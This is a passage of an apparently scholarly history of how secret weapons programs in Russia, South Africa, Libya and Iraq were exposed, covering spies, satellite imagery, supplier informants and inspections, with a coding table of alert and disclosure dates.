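In September 1992, after further defections, Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States admitting the Soviet violation and promising access to the Defense Ministry's biological sites. Inspectors visited other facilities until 1994, but Russian negotiators then stalled the arrangement by demanding prior agreement on definitions and procedures, and access to American military laboratories overseas, and it had collapsed by 1996. In 2014 the three main military institutes were still closed to outsiders, according to Leitenberg, and the American government was publicly questioning Russia's compliance.

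Its position later hardened. Since 2021 the State Department has assessed in its annual report on arms control compliance that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program in violation of the convention. Moscow denies this, and since Vladimir Putin came to power senior Russian officials have also in effect withdrawn Yeltsin's admission by claiming that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

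International inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile. In 2018 someone used a nerve agent of the type Mirzayanov had described to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. In 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's article, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added agents of this type to its lists of controlled chemicals.

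## South Africa and Libya, which gave up their programs

Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet germ program after almost two years of protests from Western diplomats. South Africa and Libya also announced their own secret programs, and both dismantled them and let inspectors check the result. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and destroyed them. In December 2003 Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would give up its efforts to make nuclear and chemical weapons. Foreign intelligence services were less surprised than the public. A Soviet satellite had photographed South Africa's nuclear test site in 1977, and British and American agencies had followed Libya's purchases of enrichment equipment since about 2000.

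### The shafts in the Kalahari

South Africa publicly acknowledged that it was enriching uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. In 1970 its government announced that its scientists had developed a new enrichment method, and in April 1975 the prime minister said that a pilot plant was running at Valindaba, near Pretoria. South Africa had not joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty by keeping inspectors out. De Klerk later dated the decision to build weapons to 1974.

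*U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) collects more than thirty declassified documents on what Washington knew. In March 1975, almost five years after the announcement, CIA analysts still could not say exactly how the enrichment method worked. In July 1974 the vice president of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board claimed that the country could already make nuclear weapons, but the CIA disagreed. Two years later another of the board's officials said that South Africa would have to make an atom bomb. The analysts found no convincing evidence that it was doing so and suspected that such remarks might be aimed at foreign audiences. The remarks do not count as a first alert because they added nothing specific to a general suspicion.

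The specific alert came from Moscow. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, gives the usual account in Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015). The Soviet satellite Cosmos 922 photographed a drilling site in the Kalahari desert on July 3 and 4, 1977, and a second satellite, Cosmos 932, later observed it again. On August 6 a Soviet diplomat delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev warning President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. Two days later Brezhnev wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. According to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, the Americans seem to have had similar satellite images but told their closest ally nothing until that letter arrived.

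Carter's officials drafted a reply asking for the site's coordinates, size and layout, according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of declassified assessments. By August 12 American satellites were photographing the site. The next day Philip Farley, a State Department official, recommended immediate action. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), he thought the site was probably for underground nuclear tests, though nobody could say so definitively or tell whether a test was imminent. An enrichment plant closed to inspectors and signs of weapons research strengthened the case.

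South Africa had already answered a first inquiry by saying that its program was peaceful. American officials remembered that India had said the same about its 1974 nuclear explosion. Farley therefore proposed that the United States and France, the main suppliers of South Africa's nuclear industry, jointly ask to inspect the site within days. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation. Farley reasoned that South Africa would agree to an inspection only if the site was not meant for nuclear testing, so its answer would help show what the site was for. He would also have accepted South Africa dismantling the site without admitting its purpose, provided that it promised not to test, opened its plants to safeguards and joined the NPT.

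Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told the French foreign minister that American "technical intelligence information" confirmed the Soviet claim, according to the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977). Britain and West Germany also pressed South Africa. On August 22 American diplomats told the Soviet ambassador that South Africa had assured them it did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives for any purpose, and would not test any, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. Carter discussed the matter at a press conference the next day, which South Africa's embassy reported home in the Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977). By then Soviet media had been accusing NATO countries and Israel of helping South Africa build a bomb, according to State Department (1977) instructions to an American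 embassy.

South Africa never tested a weapon at the site, but its first assurance was false. *Information Items* (Brzezinski, 1977), a note from Carter's national security adviser, relayed a more accurate assessment by U.S. intelligence agencies. They concluded that South Africa would continue through the stages of a weapons program and eventually test, though its leaders felt no urgency. The exposure probably prevented a test, but South Africa still built weapons.

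Interpreting the photographs took longer than finding the site. In September 1977, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory hurriedly estimated that the two shafts were 150 and 77.5 meters deep, calculating the second figure from the number of casing segments visible at the site. A sizable explosion in shafts that shallow would have broken through to the surface, so the estimate implied that the South Africans did not know what they were doing. Inspectors later measured the shafts at 385 and 216 meters.

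In 1978 a Livermore report used published geology to correct the mistake for the second shaft. The sand at the site ended about 75 meters down, with granite below it, and the casing lined only the sand. The drillers had ordered six granite cutters and returned one unused, and each could drill at most about 30.5 meters, so the shaft could be no deeper than 75 + 5 × 30.5 meters, or about 227. The report's range of 169 to 227 meters included the true depth. The cutter order could not have come from satellite images, so it must have come from another kind of source, perhaps a supplier's records.

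Lewis was puzzled that South Africa made so little effort to hide the site. It had no camouflage, and in October 1977 an American military attaché reported that aircraft could still fly over it. South Africa later became more careful. In April 1979 it expelled three attachés after finding a secret camera in the American embassy's aircraft, and in the 1980s it put a building over the first shaft.

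### Did a spy lead the satellites there?

An insider, rather than satellites, may have given the first alert. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, spied for Soviet military intelligence for about 20 years. He told his story to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, whose *Treasons of conscience* (2000) reports that Gerhardt gave his handlers the nuclear project's code name, *Kerktoring* ("church tower"), and told them that 70 senior scientists at a supposedly academic research council were working on the bomb's trigger. He also arranged a visit to the Kalahari test field, photographed it and sent everything to Moscow.

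Gerhardt volunteered out of hatred of apartheid. His father, a German immigrant, had been detained during the Second World War with many of the regime's future leaders. Gerhardt first offered his services to the South African Communist Party, and Moscow told him to stay in the armed forces and pursue his career. He eventually worked on liaison between the General Staff and Armscor, the state arms company. He accepted Soviet money, including money for a house in Switzerland, but denied that it was his motive, while South African prosecutors said he did everything for money. According to South African History Online's *Dieter 'Felix' Gerhardt*, the FBI arrested him in New York in 1983 on information from a Soviet defector, and a South African court convicted him of high treason.

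His account has some support. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, think the Soviet Union probably risked exposing a spy in South Africa by warning Washington. They also suspect that American officials wondered why a Soviet satellite had photographed exactly the right part of a large desert. After the warning, South African counterintelligence began looking for a leak and put Gerhardt on its first list of suspects. It soon removed him because Moscow seemed to have material that he was not entitled to see. Gerhardt says he got such material by copying keys and opening other officers' safes.

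The evidence against Gerhardt is substantial but falls short of proof. He was describing his own importance more than 20 years later, and Bergman's article gives no date for his visit to the test field. Bergman himself attributes Soviet concern to both Gerhardt's information and satellite data. Other sources may also have contributed, since Soviet-bloc spy agencies generally monitored the program, according to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*. Bidgood and Potter report that an American satellite also photographed the site on July 4, a month before Brezhnev's message. They could not establish when American analysts first studied that image, or why the Americans and Soviets were looking at the same place at the same time.

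Brezhnev's message did not name a source, so American officials could suppose that the information came from satellite photographs. NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a New Zealand press agency report drawing on the *New York Times*, quoted an intelligence official's theory that Soviet satellites were using new high-resolution cameras made in East Germany. If Gerhardt was the real source, this belief protected him for another five years.

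It is also unclear whether Gerhardt counts as an insider. His posts gave him some legitimate knowledge of the project, but he stole the rest. He fits the definition if he learned of the test site through his work, but less well if he learned of it from stolen documents. The case therefore has to be coded both ways.

### The Vela flash

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent. According to Richelson, satellites had recorded this pattern more than forty times before, and each time it was associated with a nuclear test.

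Other evidence pointed to an explosion. The Arecibo radio observatory in Puerto Rico detected a disturbance traveling through the upper atmosphere, which a Los Alamos laboratory report cited as evidence of a test. The Defense Intelligence Agency, analysts at several nuclear laboratories and a panel reporting to the director of the CIA all disagreed with the White House's scientific panel, which thought a small object had most likely struck the satellite. In 2018 Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer again argued for a test, citing underwater sound recordings and traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep.

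The first doubts were about the satellite. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) describes unusual features in the signal and an instrument that was ten years old and more than two years past its design life. Air force flights collected no radioactive debris, seismic stations recorded nothing conclusive, and a report of fission products in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. Skeptics give the most weight to the missing debris, though a small explosion over a remote, stormy ocean could have left little for aircraft to find.

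No one could prove who was responsible, either. In a paper of October 1979, White House officials assumed that there had been an explosion and thought South Africa was most likely responsible, partly because they knew so little about its program. Later evidence makes South Africa less likely. De Klerk said in 1993 that his country had never tested a weapon, and Richelson reports that nothing has since shown that South Africa understated how much enriched uranium it had made. If its uranium accounts are complete, not enough is missing for a bomb. Israel is the usual alternative, and Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed the Israelis had carried out a test.

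The flash does not change the coding of South Africa's program, because outsiders had already known about the test site for two years. It does show a limit of technical intelligence, since specialists still disagree, more than 40 years later, about what a sensor designed solely to detect nuclear explosions had picked up.

### Six bombs, unseen

After losing the use of its test site, South Africa built a gun-type bomb, a design that did not need testing. An explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Armscor made the weapons in a plain building west of Pretoria. The government planned to keep other countries uncertain about whether it had the weapons, then to tell Western powers privately if South Africa came under serious military threat, and only after that to declare or test one.

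South Africa kept American intelligence agencies guessing about its nuclear program. *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, an interagency memorandum of 1978, opens by admitting that, eight months after the Kalahari discovery, the agencies were "still far from certain" what the South Africans were doing. It cites "persuasive but circumstantial evidence" of an effort to develop weapons. In April 1979 the CIA reported soldiers at the enrichment plant for the first time and wondered whether they were guarding weapons-grade uranium. Richelson concludes that the agencies did not know the status of the bomb project during the 1980s, even after South Africa had begun producing weapons. The CIA's *South Africa* (1988) discussed whether the country had become more likely to join the NPT. South Africa had dismantled its weapons by the time it joined in July 1991.

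De Klerk had ordered the dismantling soon after he took office in 1989. South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material in 1991 without mentioning that some had been in bombs. In March 1993 de Klerk disclosed the six weapons and a seventh that was unfinished when the work stopped. Inspectors then examined the program's records and facilities, including the Kalahari shafts. The CIA director's Nonproliferation Center and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about whether to believe the declaration or suspect South Africa of hiding some enriched uranium or sending it to another country.

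No foreign government is known to have had evidence in 1993 that would have forced de Klerk to disclose the arsenal. He had other reasons. South Africa was negotiating majority rule, suspicion about its uranium accounts was damaging its reputation, and his successors would have learned of the program anyway. His disclosure therefore comes closer to a genuine self-declaration than Yeltsin's admission does, though it came 16 years after the world learned of the test site.

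### Why no employee spoke

Nobody who worked on the weapons is known to have exposed them before de Klerk did. The simplest explanation is that few people could have. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said that fewer than 1,000 people took part over the program's life, with at most 250 at any time. That amounts to fewer than 4,000 person-years over 15 years. The Soviet biological program employed about 65,000 people. If its staffing had been constant, it would have used more than a million person-years in the 18 years before Pasechnik left. On these rough figures, South African employees could have been as willing to talk as Soviet ones and still have produced no defector.

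The staff may also have been less willing to disclose the program. The government chose people it trusted for a project meant to protect white rule, and senior officials belonged to the same Afrikaner networks. Until 1991 they were breaking no treaty, and no inspectorate was entitled to their information. Rotblat's scheme for citizen reporting assumed a universal treaty that would oblige people to report what they knew, but under South African law doing so was a serious crime. An employee might also have thought there was little left to reveal, since foreign governments had accused the country of seeking a bomb since 1977. One case is not enough to separate these causes, and interviews with former staff would be biased toward people who had stayed loyal.

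Renfrew Christie, an academic who opposed apartheid, reported on the program from outside it. He used his access to the state electricity company's records to study how much power the uranium plant consumed, from which he could estimate its output, and he passed information to the African National Congress. The police arrested him in 1979, and he spent about seven years in prison. His reports are not known to have given any government its first alert, and Gerhardt remains the only spy with a serious claim to having done so.

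### Libya's suppliers

Libya had joined the NPT in 1975, so its secret purchases, unlike South Africa's program, broke treaty commitments. It also lacked South Africa's scientists and uranium industry, and bought most of what it needed from one network, run by Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a metallurgist, had brought centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and built Pakistan's enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which throws the slightly heavier isotope outward. Khan later used his own suppliers to sell the technology abroad, including to Iran. His associates managed sales from Dubai and set up a workshop in Malaysia to make parts, and engineers in South Africa built the pipework for feeding gas into Libya's machines.

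The IAEA's 2004 reports describe what Libya then told inspectors. It had decided in July 1995 to revive its nuclear work. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and most of the parts for another 200. It received two of a more advanced type in 2000, and ordered parts for 10,000 more. Large shipments started arriving in December 2002. The network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. By 2003 Libya had assembled only small groups of the older machines and, by its own account, had enriched no uranium. The agency also learned of undeclared experiments from the 1980s, which inspectors had missed while visiting Libya's one declared research reactor.

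Western intelligence services had discovered much of this while it was happening. The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes several years of joint work by British and American agencies against the Khan network. By 2000 British analysts knew that the network had a Middle Eastern customer for its enrichment technology, and they thought the customer was Libya. By 2002 they considered the network central to Libya's nuclear program. The agencies delayed shutting the network down to learn more about it and its other customers, and decided to act when the danger from its sales began to outweigh the value of watching it. The reviewers praised this work but acknowledged that they had chosen cases in which intelligence had helped to uncover hidden activity.

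The review did not name human sources. George Tenet, then CIA director, said in February 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. Hansen dates the Swiss businessman's recruitment to 2000, and press reports identified the man as a member of the Tinner family. Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who had known Khan since the 1970s, worked for the network, as did his sons Urs and Marco. Urs supervised production at the Malaysian workshop, so he knew what Libya was buying and when it would ship. In 2009 he told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about a delivery of centrifuge parts to Libya.

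According to Hansen, the family also helped the CIA secretly sabotage mechanical and electrical equipment that the network shipped, which slowed its customers' programs. German and Swiss authorities nevertheless arrested and jailed the Tinners in 2004 and 2005 for exporting illegal equipment, and the investigation uncovered their work for the CIA. The Swiss government had many of the case files destroyed in 2007, over the objections of some Swiss and European officials, who thought it could have protected the files instead. A Swiss court convicted all three men in 2012 but did not send them back to prison. The Tinners count as insiders because they chose to inform, although they had made money from the network before they helped to expose it and probably acted partly to protect themselves.

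### From March to December 2003

Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, and Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence in mid-March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq. They offered to discuss weapons of mass destruction in return for better relations. British and American officers met secretly with Libyan officials over the following months and with Gaddafi in September. Meanwhile, the network kept shipping, and Libya did not let experts see its facilities.

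In early October the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya, passed through the Suez Canal. At the request of American and British officials, the owner diverted it to Taranto, Italy, where searchers removed five containers of centrifuge parts made by the Malaysian workshop. Later that month Libya admitted a team of British and American experts, and a second visit followed in December. Between the visits, according to the journalist Judith Miller, American officials gave the Libyans a recording of a 2002 conversation between Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear program. On December 19 Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would give up its programs and accept inspections. Libya later handed over the weapon designs and the centrifuges.

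The interception of the *BBC China* was well informed, but the IAEA reported that another container of centrifuge parts aboard the ship had escaped the search and reached Libya in March 2004.

### The seizure or the negotiations

Officials in the Bush administration argued that force and interdiction had persuaded Gaddafi. Robert Joseph, who handled weapons proliferation at the White House and helped negotiate the final agreement, gave particular weight to the *BBC China* seizure. For seven months after first approaching the other side, the Libyans had held talks but shown no one a nuclear site. They had also let a large centrifuge order continue, which suggests they hoped to settle the dispute over their weapons while keeping the most important part. Within weeks of the seizure, they admitted foreign experts. Joseph's explanation closely fits the order of events from October to December.

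Two former officials, Martin Indyk and Flynt Leverett, replied that the administration was claiming credit for a policy change that had begun years earlier. Libya wanted to escape sanctions that had harmed its economy and isolated it since the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, and in 1999 it handed over two suspects for trial. According to Indyk, Libyan representatives offered in secret talks that year to give up chemical weapons, but the Clinton administration wanted the Lockerbie case settled first. Leverett emphasized that in 2003 American officials finally made a clear offer to lift American sanctions if Libya ended its weapons programs. Gaddafi's representatives had made their approach long before the ship left Dubai, so the seizure cannot explain why negotiations started.

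Sanctions and the prospect of better relations best explain why Libya wanted an agreement, while the seizure, with the recording, better explains why the agreement covered the centrifuges, which Libya is not known to have offered in 1999. The IAEA's dates support this distinction, since the program was expanding and large shipments of parts had started arriving only three months before Libya's approach. Gaddafi might have given up the centrifuges eventually without the seizure, but there is no evidence that he would have done so by December 2003. The invasion of Iraq also influenced the timing, but nobody can show how much, because it came within days of Libya's approach.

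Under the rule for confessions under pressure, the seized cargo gets the credit for revealing Libya's program. Officials knew which ship to stop because they had informants in the network. If the December announcement is attributed to general sanctions instead, it counts as a self-declaration. Either way, Western governments already had strong evidence of the nuclear program.

### What Libya kept back

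Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tons of mustard agent, chemicals for making nerve agents, and more than 3,000 empty aerial bombs. It also declared its factory at Rabta. In 1988, the United States had publicly accused Libya of building the factory to make chemical weapons. Inspectors verified the declared stocks, and Libya crushed the bombs with bulldozers.

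The declaration was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported several hundred artillery shells and a few aerial bombs filled with mustard agent. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed the find in January 2012. Gaddafi's officials had therefore hidden usable weapons for almost eight years while inspectors were visiting the country, and no insider is known to have told the inspectors.

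Outsiders had detailed information on Libya's nuclear purchases, and the IAEA judged Libya's account of them broadly consistent with its own findings. Outsiders seem to have known much less about the filled shells, which were small, easy to store and old enough to need no foreign supplier. Libya may have been honest only where it expected a lie to be caught. A simpler explanation is that Gaddafi regarded the nuclear program as an expensive failure and the shells as a useful reserve.

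### Coding the two countries

| Program | Start | First alert | Confirmation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, nuclear | 1974 | Satellite, July 1977; otherwise a recruited agent (Gerhardt), 1977 or earlier | Satellite, August 1977 | August 1977 for the test site, from Soviet accusations; March 1993 for the weapons, by self-declaration |
| Libya, nuclear | 1995 | Probably insiders at a supplier, about 2000; otherwise unknown | Interdiction after an insider's tip, October 2003 | Forced admission, December 2003; otherwise self-declaration |
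| Libya, chemical | 1980s | Unknown source, 1980s | Unknown source, 1980s | American accusation, 1988 |

South Africa's program was about three years old at first alert and confirmation. I date confirmation to 1977 because governments then had enough evidence to act, and they did. None of them had proof of a finished weapon until 1993. If confirmation requires that proof, the credit goes to de Klerk and the lag is 19 years.

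In the main coding, neither the strict nor the broad count includes South Africa as a program exposed by an insider. Both would include it if Gerhardt's report came first and he learned of the test site through his work. Even then, his information may have made little practical difference, because the site was in the open and an American satellite had photographed it by July 4.

Libya's nuclear program belongs in the broad count because, without the Tinners, officials might have noticed the centrifuge trade but would have had little chance of choosing the right ship at the right time. It belongs in the strict count only if a supplier's employee, rather than an intercepted message, first pointed to Libya as a customer. Hansen and the Butler Review both date the relevant intelligence to about 2000, too close together to show whether the employee or the intercept came first. If the program began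 with the 1995 decision, the first alert came about five years later and confirmation about eight. Counting from the undeclared experiments of the 1980s would add more than a decade. Libya's chemical program belongs in neither count unless the source of the early reports about Rabta was an insider, perhaps at one of the foreign companies that helped build the plant.

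## Iraq before and after the 1991 war

A supplier's staff told Western agencies about Libya's centrifuge orders while the goods were still in transit. Iraq had also bought heavily abroad in the 1980s, and Western governments believed it wanted a bomb, but they learned its main method of enriching uranium only after defeating its army in the 1991 Gulf War. Different sources exposed its nuclear and biological programs, so each needs its own history. Its chemical weapons were no secret, because its army had used them against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds. Because analysts had missed one program before 1991, they were readier to believe in weapons that informants made up before the 2003 invasion.

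### What inspectors and intelligence agencies believed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. IAEA inspectors went there twice a year, mainly to check the fuel of two research reactors. Thorne (1992) estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Davis and Kay write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency could ask for a special inspection outside the declared areas but had never done so in any country, and that no NPT member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied data to justify one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so it would probably have rejected a tip from one.

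In late November 1990, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, inspectors checked the fuel again and could account for all of it, according to Hansard (1990). They were right, but the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had planned to divert the fuel's highly enriched uranium after this routine visit and turn it into metal for a weapon by April 1991. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. According to a history on exportcontrols.info, IAEA inspectors later concluded that Iraq could have finished a bomb design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had overcome certain technical problems. A warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken significantly longer.

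Intelligence agencies had better leads, mostly from Iraq's purchases abroad. In 1988 buyers working for Iraq approached a California company for capacitors suited to nuclear detonators. The company told American officials, who ran an undercover operation with the British until customs officers seized the goods at Heathrow in March 1990. Paul Henderson, who ran the British machine-tool maker Matrix Churchill, was reporting to the intelligence service MI6 on what his Iraqi customers were buying. Governments learned from such purchases that Iraq had a program, but not where most of it was.

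In 1990 American analysts thought Iraq might make one crude device in under a year if it rushed, but was 5 to 10 years from producing bombs in series. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) adds that most experts assumed Iraq was relying on centrifuges. Just before the bombing campaign, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Al Furat, where Iraq meant to manufacture centrifuges, was not attacked because planners thought it was an ordinary industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

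### Enrichment by magnets

Everyone overlooked electromagnetic isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. A machine called a calutron fires a beam of uranium ions, or electrically charged atoms, through a strong magnetic field. The heavier uranium-238 ions follow a wider curve than the uranium-235 ions, so separate pockets can collect each kind. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It then gave them up because they were slow and used enormous amounts of electricity, and it declassified much of the technical information.

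American analysts discounted calutrons because they remembered them as slow and inefficient. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and blame independent experts and the IAEA as well as the agencies. The method suited Iraq very well. The country had cheap hydroelectric power that lay idle much of the time, and its engineers used microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-assisted controls to run the machines longer between stops. Export controls also did not cover the components. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. Iraq ordered the calutrons' huge iron cores from a European foundry as rough castings, to specifications that would arouse no suspicion, and finished them at home.

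According to Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who seems to have led the program, Iraq turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Work on calutrons began the following year at Tuwaitha. The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and a copy was under construction at Ash Sharqat in northern Iraq. The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 calutrons. At full design performance, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the war began, eight calutrons were running, well below design performance. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced a total of about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, far too low for a weapon.

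Davis and Kay estimated that the whole nuclear program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. None of them is publicly known to have told a foreign government about the calutrons before the war. Iraqis knew they could be punished for disobedience. Hussain al-Shahristani, a leading nuclear chemist, had refused to work on weapons and spent eleven years in prison before escaping during the 1991 bombing.

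### How the calutrons came to light

The earliest evidence may have come from hostages. After invading Kuwait, Iraq held several hundred Westerners as human shields at sites it expected the allies to bomb, and it released the last in December 1990. American analysts collected particles from the clothing of people who had been held near nuclear sites. A calutron leaves an unusual trace because the pocket that collects uranium-238 receives hardly any uranium-235, so the uranium there is far more depleted than uranium from most other processes. In mid-1991 an American official said that the particles had pointed to calutrons, but that the agencies had not thought them conclusive until they had more direct information. Officials would not say whether the particles carried this depleted signature, and nobody has published when a laboratory recognized it.

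If analysts did recognize it before the bombing began, the people choosing targets do not seem to have benefited. Davis and Kay recount that during the war Tarmiya was on file as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the allies that the site mattered, so they flattened it and Ash Sharqat, whose buildings were identical, still without knowing what the buildings were for.

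The cease-fire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work. On April 18 Iraq denied having any, and nine days later it admitted to some nuclear material and facilities. The first IAEA team arrived on May 14, looking for centrifuges. At Tuwaitha it found that Iraqis had stripped the wrecked buildings, burned records and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover traces of their work. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and long rows of identical electrical cabinets. Iraq said the site made transformers, but the building lacked the metalworking and coil-winding equipment needed to make them.

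While that team was in Iraq, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled and told American officials that he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. He had trained abroad and gone home in May 1990 to get his family out, but the authorities forced him into the program, so he had known its secrets for about a year at most. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it "much easier" to work out what Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were. Veterans of the American wartime calutron project then studied the first team's photographs from Tarmiya.

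Thorne reports that immediately after the first team left, satellite reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs outside Tuwaitha. The discs were pole pieces, the iron faces of the calutron magnets. On June 23 a second team tried to see them at a military camp at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the team out for three days, and the camp was empty when the inspectors got in.

American analysts had meanwhile watched trucks take the discs to another camp near Fallujah. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992), Washington sent Kay, who was leading the team, a coded message within hours. Kay later said that the Americans were giving "raw intelligence data to people who didn't have security clearances." On June 28 the inspectors arrived at Fallujah unannounced. They were refused entry but persuaded the Iraqis to let them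 climb a water tower inside the fence, and from there they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Two inspectors drove around the camp through village markets and photographed the convoy, which was carrying the magnets half uncovered. Iraqi security men fired shots but did not get the film.

The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), the French text of its report on the two missions, gives the supporting evidence. One laboratory at Tuwaitha had a 7.4-megawatt power supply, far more than its declared use required. At another site, which Iraqi officials described first as a truck repair shop and then as a machine shop, inspectors found a strongly magnetized overhead crane. On July 7 Iraq declared that it had worked on several enrichment methods, and it soon handed over drawings. It also admitted to nearly 400 tons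 of unreported natural uranium. On July 18 the IAEA's governors found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the case later led the agency to adopt the Additional Protocol.

Iraq still insisted that it had no weapons design. In September a team of 45 led by Kay entered two buildings in central Baghdad at dawn on successive days. It found payroll and purchasing records, along with calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the uranium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Guards kept the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, during which the inspectors read documents to headquarters by telephone. They left with some 70,000 pages. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and even the room. Davis and Kay write that the inspectors had known of the target for some time. Both accounts could be true if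 an earlier source had identified the building and the defector the room, but nobody has confirmed that. In October Iraq acknowledged weapons research and admitted the role of Al Atheer, the site where it had planned to develop the bomb.

The defector deserves much of the credit for revealing the calutrons, although satellites were already tracking the discs, and the power supply at Tarmiya would have puzzled inspectors until someone thought of magnets. But Iraqi crews were demolishing the evidence week by week, and if the inspectors had learned of the magnets a few months later, they might not have found any. The defector was less reliable about quantities. Press reports attributed to him a claim that Iraq had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors that July estimated that it could have made at most about 3. An official familiar with his testimony said he had no first-hand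 knowledge of the amounts.

### The missing growth medium

The biological program stayed hidden through four years of inspections. American commanders had suspected it before the war. By September 1990 they had linked ten sites, including a laboratory complex at Salman Pak, to chemical or biological weapons, and they vaccinated some of their troops against anthrax. But Coalition intelligence and bombers missed the main production plant, Al Hakam (Cordesman 1998). Iraq told UNSCOM that the plant made animal feed, and its fermenters, like Biopreparat's, could have had an innocent use.

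In the autumn of 1994, according to FAS, UNSCOM's analysts reviewed everything they had gathered and tried to draw up a material balance, an account of what Iraq had acquired and where it had gone. One item was growth medium, a nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. That December they asked a handful of governments about sales to Iraq. Israel supplied papers showing that the British company Oxoid had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium in the 1980s, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

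UNSCOM estimated that Iraq had imported about 39 metric tons of growth medium, most of it in 1988. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, which use medium to identify infections. But Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tons would have lasted them at least 195 years, and medium spoils within a few years. Iraq had also bought it in drums of 25 kilograms or more, whereas diagnostic laboratories want small bottles that they can finish soon after opening. UNSCOM could trace only about 22 tons. Iraqi officials said they had sent the other 17 tons to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the medium in 1991.

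The calculation could not identify the germ or show whether anyone had put it into a weapon, but it left few civilian explanations for so much medium. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved* quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that the quantities had "no civilian utility" in a country with so little biotechnology. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted on July 1, 1995, that it had used the medium to produce biological agents. Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who led the work, told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, that Iraq had grown germs and toxins at Al Hakam but had never loaded them into weapons and had since destroyed them.

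### What Hussein Kamel added

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the ministry responsible for Iraq's secret weapons. On August 8, 1995, he arrived in Jordan and asked for refuge. Taha had admitted production more than five weeks before Kamel left, so his defection did not reveal the biological program. Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel in August 2002 as proof that defectors had often taught the United States more than inspections had, and many people have since credited him with revealing the program.

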